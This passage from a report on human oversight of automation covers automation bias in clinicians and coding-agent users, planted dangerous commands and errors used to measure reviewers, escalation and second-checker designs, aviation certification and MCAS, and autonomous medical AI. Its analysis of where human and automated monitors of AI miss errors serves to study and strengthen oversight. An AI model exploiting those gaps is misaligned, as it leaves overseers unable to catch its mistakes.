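The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) recounts that Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Police in London judged a live system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

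### Noticing and understanding a mistake

An overseer lowers risk only if they notice a mistake, understand it, have the time and authority to act, and have no strong reason to let it pass. For example, a reviewer who notices 70% of errors but has time to deal with only half of those stops 35% of all errors.

Some of the clearest evidence on whether people notice an AI system's mistakes comes from radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

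These figures don't transfer directly to hospitals. The AI system was simulated, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, and a 30% error rate is high. The experiment also compared good suggestions with bad ones, so part of the gap may come from the good ones helping.

A later study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested a commercial product with ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. Readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the software missed when reading without it, and 39% when reading with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on those images slightly less often and for less time. The study had only ten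 readers and 14 missed cancers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the direction matches the earlier experiment.

When the software raised false alarms, the same readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% unaided. A false alarm marks a particular spot that the reader can examine and dismiss, but there is no such mark to question when the software misses a cancer. Experience can also help readers resist false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

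Programmers have a similar problem with silent errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed a check, and sometimes defective code that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks. This is discouraging because software can detect a failed check by itself, so a person is most needed when nothing has visibly failed.

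Mistakes are also harder to recognise when they seem to be supported by evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians a series of questions, then showed them an AI's answers with citations and let them change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since physicians who already doubted their answer might have been more inclined to see support for the AI's.

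General training in AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough. All 44 physicians in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal advice on six invented cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

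Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Time, authority and motive

Checking takes time, and alerts can make it take longer. The mammogram readers took a median of 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more places. A reviewer with a fixed daily quota has to take those nine seconds from other cases. Long tasks take even more time to check because they have more steps. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a person might be more useful.

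Many policies focus on who has the authority to decide. Of the 41 policy documents that Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Discretion lets a person overrule the algorithm but doesn't help them decide when to do so. Green cites studies in which American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some of the overrides may have been justified, but treating defendants with the same score differently by race is hard to defend.

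Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies depend on. Most of the research behind this conclusion predates today's language models. The newer trials support the worry about over-reliance, but they also show people improving their own work with AI.

A reviewer with time and authority may still prefer to approve. Their manager might complain about delays, or years of good results might make another check seem pointless. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they stopped paying attention once they knew the system was "doing a good job".

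### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

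When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One experiment found both patterns with the same design. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

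The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments might explain this.

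The dermatology experiment seems to fit this pattern. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 87.5% of the time, based on Chanda and colleagues' figures for supported and unsupported answers. With its help, the physicians were right 82.6% of the time, though on a somewhat larger set of questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

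Other recent trials are more favourable to oversight. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of an AI's responses. They caught most of them, and cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% may be too low, since it includes only the hallucinations they reported. In the pathology trial *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, adopting its error caused harm, strictly defined. This was 0.2% of all observations, but about a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong.

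Average accuracy is an incomplete test of oversight because it counts every mistake equally. If a clerk wrongly delays ten good payments and stops one €900 payment to a fraudster, the number of mistakes goes up, but the company may still be better off. The research therefore suggests that people overseeing systems that outperform them should concentrate on mistakes that do far more harm than a false alarm, but it doesn't show that they should stop checking.

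### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's early 2026 study of Claude Code shows people moving from in the loop to on the loop. Experienced users let the agent run without approvals in more of their sessions, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

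That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that did measure how often people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check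 by default, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, 5% is very low for an obviously dangerous command.

Real users approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject many of them for reasons of taste.

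### A thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 1% wrong, and one employee reviews them all. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has about 29 seconds for each action. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors at first, but only 20% after months of mostly correct work, because attention fades. Meanwhile, the provider improves the software and halves its error rate. The reviewer then misses four errors a day, the same number as at the start.

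| Situation | Wrong actions a day | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Attention has faded | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Attention has faded, software has improved | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The improved software with the tired reviewer lets through as many errors as the original software with the attentive one. The company might not realise this if it counts only the errors its reviewer catches. That count falls from six a day to one, so the company may conclude that the software has become six times safer.

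The fall from 60% to 20% is hypothetical, but there is evidence for its direction. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it becomes rarer. An overseer can therefore become worse at catching software's errors as the software improves and makes fewer of them.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose one of the errors that get through is a payment to a fraudster. The log records the reviewer's approval, so the company may well blame the reviewer. But the company chose the workload, and the provider built the agent that made the mistake.

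In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term for cases in which people blame someone who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish developed it by studying well-known accidents and how the media covered them. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but the ethnography organisation EPIC explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can be unintentional or deliberate.

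Oversight rules can make the problem worse. Green argues that they let vendors and public agencies pass the blame for a faulty algorithm to front-line staff. Instead of defending the algorithm, an agency can say that a trained person made the final decision.

Excusing reviewers altogether would be a mistake, since someone who can never be at fault has less reason to read carefully. A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The reviewer would be responsible for errors that an attentive person could have caught in 29 seconds, and the company would be responsible for allowing no more time than that.

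### Making oversight more reliable

Reviewers could check a random sample properly instead of glancing at everything. An employee who spends nearly ten minutes on each of 50 actions a day will find an error only about every other day, and almost all other errors will get through. But after 20 working days they will have checked 1,000 actions, which is enough to detect a large rise in the error rate. Sampling suits reversible actions because the company can repair the damage after it finds out what is going wrong.

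Escalation sends a person only the doubtful cases. Suppose the agent refers the 100 actions it is least sure about, and these contain seven of the day's ten errors. Errors then make up 7% of what the reviewer sees, instead of 1%. If that keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 60%, the reviewer stops about four errors and six of the ten get through, compared with eight for the tired reviewer who read everything. Claude Code already does something similar, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

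A system that escalates cases only when it is unsure won't escalate its confident errors, so a separate check may work better. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with planted errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second checker improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Three models trained on similar material might miss the same errors.

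The order of work also matters. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. This protects them from being swayed by a wrong answer, but it gives up much of the time the AI might have saved. Pesapane also wants them to record every disagreement with the AI, so that their department learns where its tool fails.

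Limits on irreversible actions make oversight depend less on the reviewer's attention. A company could let its agent draft, sort and file freely but require approval for anything it can't undo. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a reviewer would review eight of every 1,000 actions and could spend an hour on each. An agent that mainly pays invoices would need a different limit, such as approval only for new bank accounts, because most of its actions are hard to reverse.

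Planting errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. If the company adds 20 false invoices to the day's 1,000 actions, about 3% of what the reviewer sees is wrong, instead of 1%. If the reviewer catches only four of the 20, the company learns that its safeguard is weak before a fraudster discovers it. Software must block the planted payments even when the reviewer approves them. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, so the fakes need to resemble the agent's real mistakes.

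Green would move the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Before a public agency used an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. This would stop agencies from using a human reviewer to excuse an algorithm they shouldn't have adopted.

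Requiring public approval would delay useful algorithms as well as bad ones. Institutional approval also can't account for one applicant's unusual circumstances, so applicants would still need someone who can listen to them and change the decision. Public approval would be excessive for a private company's invoice agent, but requiring evidence would not be. A regulator could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the deployer has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch, under their normal workload and after several months in the job.

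## Autonomy in aviation

Regulators have let autopilots land airliners with passengers on board since the 1960s, but only after approving the design. A manufacturer needs a type certificate to sell a new model of aircraft. To get one, it must show how likely each system is to fail, what would happen if it did, and how the pilots would respond.

### Failure classes and software levels

Engineers first classify each possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. European and American guidance for large aircraft sets a maximum probability for each class of failure, and the class also determines how carefully programmers must develop any software involved.

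| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

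In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can cause at most one accident per billion hours to stay within that rate. The figure of 100 was an assumption, so the target is less exact than it looks. If an aircraft model meets the target, a given catastrophic failure will probably never happen to any aircraft of that model. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours, which gives about a 9% chance of that failure happening.

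Engineers can measure how often a pump wears out, but a programming mistake causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, and testing can't establish a rate as low as one in a billion, as Butler and Finelli showed. Regulators therefore require more rigorous software development where a failure would be worse, rather than a failure probability. Developers usually follow the standard DO-178C, which sets 26 objectives for level D software and 71 for level A. Programmers must trace requirements to the code that fulfils them and to the tests that check them, and at level A someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

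Suppose a program moves part of the tail only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes four of the eight possible combinations, one with all three conditions true and three with exactly one false. If the tests never run some of the code, the programmers have to explain why it is there, which can expose functions that nobody asked for.

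These methods suit software whose correct behaviour someone can write down in advance. They provide much less protection if the written requirements are wrong.

### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system follows radio beams to the runway and uses a radar altimeter to determine when to raise the nose. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident carrying passengers from Paris touched down at Heathrow under automatic control. The airline had a strong motive to automate landings because fog could close its home airport for days at a time.

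Engineers automated landing gradually. At first the autopilot controlled only the aircraft's pitch in the last seconds before touchdown, while a pilot steered by hand and stood ready to disconnect it. Engineers then added control of the engines and left the automatic steering on for longer, until the aircraft could land by itself. The Trident's autopilot had three channels working in parallel and disconnected any channel whose output differed from that of the other two.

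Automatic landing has a narrow operational domain. On a Boeing 747-400, for example, the limits are 25 knots of headwind or crosswind and 10 knots of tailwind, and the crosswind limit falls to 5 knots if an engine has failed. The domain also includes equipment and people outside the aircraft. The runway needs accurate radio beams, and in fog controllers must leave more space between arrivals, because an aircraft taxiing away can distort the beam guiding the next one. Much of the system's reliability therefore comes from adapting the airport to it, and city streets can rarely be adapted in this way.

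Airline pilots supervise these landings. Garmin's Autoland, for smaller aircraft, can land the aircraft when no pilot is able to help. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it engages by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio announcements, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in real use.

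Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft near Denver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

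Both pilots were conscious when Garmin's Emergency Autoland landed their King Air B200, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The aircraft's operator said they had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin pressure had dropped. They also couldn't take over some of the system's functions and leave it the rest. They watched it throughout, ready to take back control. Garmin called this the system's first start-to-finish use in a real emergency, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

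The landing is good evidence that the system can work outside tests, but it wasn't a test of flying with nobody able to step in. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that works only 5% of the time could succeed on its first use. Autoland doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion to be worth having. If a lone pilot collapses, the passengers' alternative is probably a crash, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of them. The case for leaving it on is less clear when two healthy pilots are aboard.

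### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines mounted further forward. When the nose was very high, the engines produced extra lift and the controls felt lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training.

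Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

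The design passed because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, correct it and, if necessary, cut power to the tail's motor. An unwanted activation in normal flight therefore counted only as a major failure, and the rules against single faults didn't apply. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might respond too slowly, the same failure would have counted as catastrophic, and the rules would have forbidden reliance on one sensor.

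There were reasons to doubt the assumption. A 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A real fault would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so pilots would have to find the cause while several alarms were going off.

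On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. A different crew had experienced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also cut the power, but their aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

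After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In-service monitoring had produced a warning, but the regulator didn't act on it strongly enough.

The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who checked compliance on the agency's behalf. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could never employ enough people to check everything. But those engineers work for a company that wants approval quickly, and in this case key FAA staff didn't know how much more powerful MCAS had become.

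Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA now approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and can penalise managers who interfere with them. It may not delegate findings about critical design features of large aircraft until it has validated the assumptions about how people will behave. By the time the act passed, the FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again in the United States after 20 months on the ground. The new MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

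MCAS, the flight-control system involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was conventional software, not AI, and it did what its requirements specified. Better programming would not have prevented the crashes, because the mistakes were in the requirements and in the assumption about how pilots would respond.

### Software with learned behaviour

Machine learning removes much of what DO-178C checks. Nobody writes a requirement for each behavior of a neural network, and engineers can't trace any one of its millions of numerical weights to a sentence in a specification. Coverage tests also stop being useful, because every input involves all of the network's neurons to some degree. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

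A trained network with fixed weights responds consistently to similar inputs, but it is hard to show that it will respond correctly to inputs unlike those in its training data. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, therefore wants "learning assurance", which moves much of the checking from code to data. Developers must show that the training data cover the operational domain, test the network on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. They must then show that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did on the computers used to train it.

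Regulators still don't trust these methods with functions whose failure would be most serious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only at levels C and D, and only if they were trained on labelled examples before entering service. The first version of a joint industry standard also goes no higher than level C. A neural network could therefore suggest a course to the pilots long before it could control the aircraft when a mistake would kill everyone on board.

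The FAA relies more on individual projects, and adds to its existing rules only where they clearly don't work. In one early project, Collins Aerospace replaced a slower algorithm with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network belongs to level D because a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The company supplied the network's intended conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy existing rules. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and will start with learned AI.

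EASA's approach gives companies a fuller idea of the evidence they will need, while the FAA's avoids writing detailed rules for products that nobody has tried to certify. The FAA also worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on how the finished network performs. This concern seems reasonable because a careful process can still produce a bad model.

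### Europe's levels of AI

EASA grades AI into four main levels by how much authority people hand over to it. A conference paper by EASA (2026) describes these levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, describes how level 3 is divided.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
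| 1 | Provides information or suggests decisions | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and acts on them | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Takes no part |

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the AI Act, under which the EU must carry the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. It covers only level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a planned second proposal that would apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

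Level 3 appears in a proposed third concept paper, which EASA published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. The paper is non-binding guidance. It covers operations in which the human user "may be either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that reason from explicit knowledge.

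The paper offers two safeguards for level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Like other forms of escalation, this misses mistakes the system makes confidently. Under delegated oversight, a separate system takes over the supervisor's job. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, and it is hard to see how a machine alone could meet that requirement. A second system could still improve safety if it didn't share the first one's weaknesses.

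The paper also proposes to give credit for harm that AI prevents. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. If developers showed that an AI system made flying safer overall, for example by preventing ten collisions for each one it caused, they could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, such as C instead of B. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. The proposal could bring useful systems into service sooner, but the evidence of a benefit would have to be strong, because lowering the assurance level reduces the checks that might disprove the benefit.

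In its conference paper, EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants people to have a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, a test that Boeing's assumption about MCAS would probably have failed.

### Flying with fewer pilots

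Manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. EASA required either arrangement to be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

In June 2025, EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two, even during cruise. Its main concerns are detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs, since a lone pilot can't easily go to the toilet.

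The research behind the decision included surveys, interviews and experiments in two airliner simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compare the proposal with the short naps that pilots can already take. A nap lasts at most 45 minutes, and the pilot then waits 20 minutes before taking control. The proposed rests would last 120 to 150 minutes. When a problem cut a rest short, crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. Most participants in one experiment also struggled to keep the newly woken pilot from working during the required recovery period.

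The experiments did not find that grogginess made crews perform worse, though at least one experiment had few participants. Manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they planned to support a lone pilot, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. EASA therefore concluded that those who wanted the change had not met the burden of proof it placed on them, not that one pilot is necessarily more dangerous. It now wants new cockpit technology to be proven with two pilots present before it considers removing one.

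### Drones beyond visual range

The FAA treats lower-risk flights, such as drone flights, as a way to gain experience with AI. Since 2016, its rules for small commercial drones have normally required the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, though it grants exceptions case by case. In August 2025 it proposed general rules for longer flights. Drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) could fly below 400 feet, mostly under automatic control, with a person overseeing them and able to intervene. Restrictions would increase with the number of people below.

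Manufacturers would declare that a drone meets FAA-accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. This is a much lighter check than an airliner faces, which makes sense for a small drone over farmland because nobody is aboard and few people are underneath. But a 600 kg aircraft could kill people on the ground, so restrictions on where it flies have to provide much of the safety that certification provides for airliners.

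### What other AI could borrow

Aviation's approach to accident investigation could work well for other AI systems. Investigators try to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, and manufacturers and regulators can then correct a fault across a whole fleet. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. If a forged invoice tricks one company's AI agent, other companies using the same agent are probably vulnerable too, and an independent investigator could warn them.

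Investigators would need records of what the agent read, which tools it used and which version was running. They would also need a way to find out about failures, because a wrongly refused loan, unlike a plane crash, may look like any other refusal. An AI investigation body would therefore need mandatory reporting of failures and perhaps random audits, as well as the power to examine serious incidents.

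Type certification could also work for AI with a fixed version and a narrow domain. Its greatest advantage is control over changes, because a manufacturer can't certify one aircraft and then sell a significantly different one. Regulators could likewise require developers of other AI to repeat the relevant tests before a major update. But an airliner design may stay in service for decades, while an AI provider may replace its model within months and customers can change an agent's tools and permissions in an afternoon. Recertifying the whole system after every change might delay useful security fixes.

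Aviation regulators also deal with few manufacturers. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so a regulator can have specialists who know each design in detail. Even so, the FAA missed the changes to MCAS. Far more companies can build an agent from somebody else's model. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so it is practical to examine those models centrally. But the severity of a failure depends on what each deployer connects the model to, so deployers would have to do at least part of the failure analysis.

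## Autonomy in medicine

Medical regulators moved sooner than aviation regulators, who still keep learned software away from functions whose failure could kill. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the result. The FDA began with a task where mistakes are usually easy to correct. Renewing prescriptions is riskier, because a bad renewal can injure someone before anybody notices.

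### The first autonomous diagnosis

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. An assistant at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

The company's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialist graders with more detailed images determined who had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 87.2% of the people who had it (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

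Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The software would catch 87 of those cases and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the other 900 patients, so roughly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral means an extra appointment for the patient. A missed case is worse, but the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should have another test within a year.

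The authorisation was also limited to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics had to use one model of camera. The software doesn't look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result doesn't mean that the eyes are healthy.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. This seems right, because most primary care doctors can't read retinal photographs well enough to check the result. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses.

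The FDA has since authorised other autonomous systems for the same disease. In a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested what such a system adds to ordinary care. All of those offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. A specialist may well be more accurate than the software, but patients benefit from that accuracy only if they see one.

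The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and leaves any that might be abnormal to a person. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software correctly held back 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, whereas radiologists had identified 72.3% of them as abnormal in their original reports. Part of that gap probably comes from minor findings that the radiologists didn't think worth mentioning. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

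Because of this caution, the software could have reported only 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself. Oxipit's approach gives the software full autonomy over a small group of easy cases and none over the rest.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

A system that reads one kind of image has few possible outputs, but generative AI can produce almost any text. One chatbot may explain a drug, advise a patient and prepare a prescription in the same conversation. An FDA discussion paper published in August 2026 proposes grading each function of a medical device that uses generative AI along two axes.

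One axis concerns what the function does. The examples here are illustrations, using a chatbot that deals with blood thinners.

| What the function does | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Explains how blood thinners work |
| Gives information that directs an action | Tells a patient to stop taking the drug before surgery |
| Acts under supervision | Prepares a renewal for a doctor to approve |
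| Acts autonomously | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy |

The other axis is the severity of the consequences if an output is wrong. Renewing a prescription for hay fever tablets involves the same degree of autonomy as renewing one for a blood thinner, but a mistake with the blood thinner could be fatal, so the grid would grade the two renewals differently.

The paper also proposes a competency assessment modelled on clinical training, in which medical students pass exams, then treat patients under supervision, and work alone only after their supervisors have seen them do the job well. Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician, made a similar proposal in a Health Affairs article described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. He called for a licensure framework with common standards for when AI is ready to practise.

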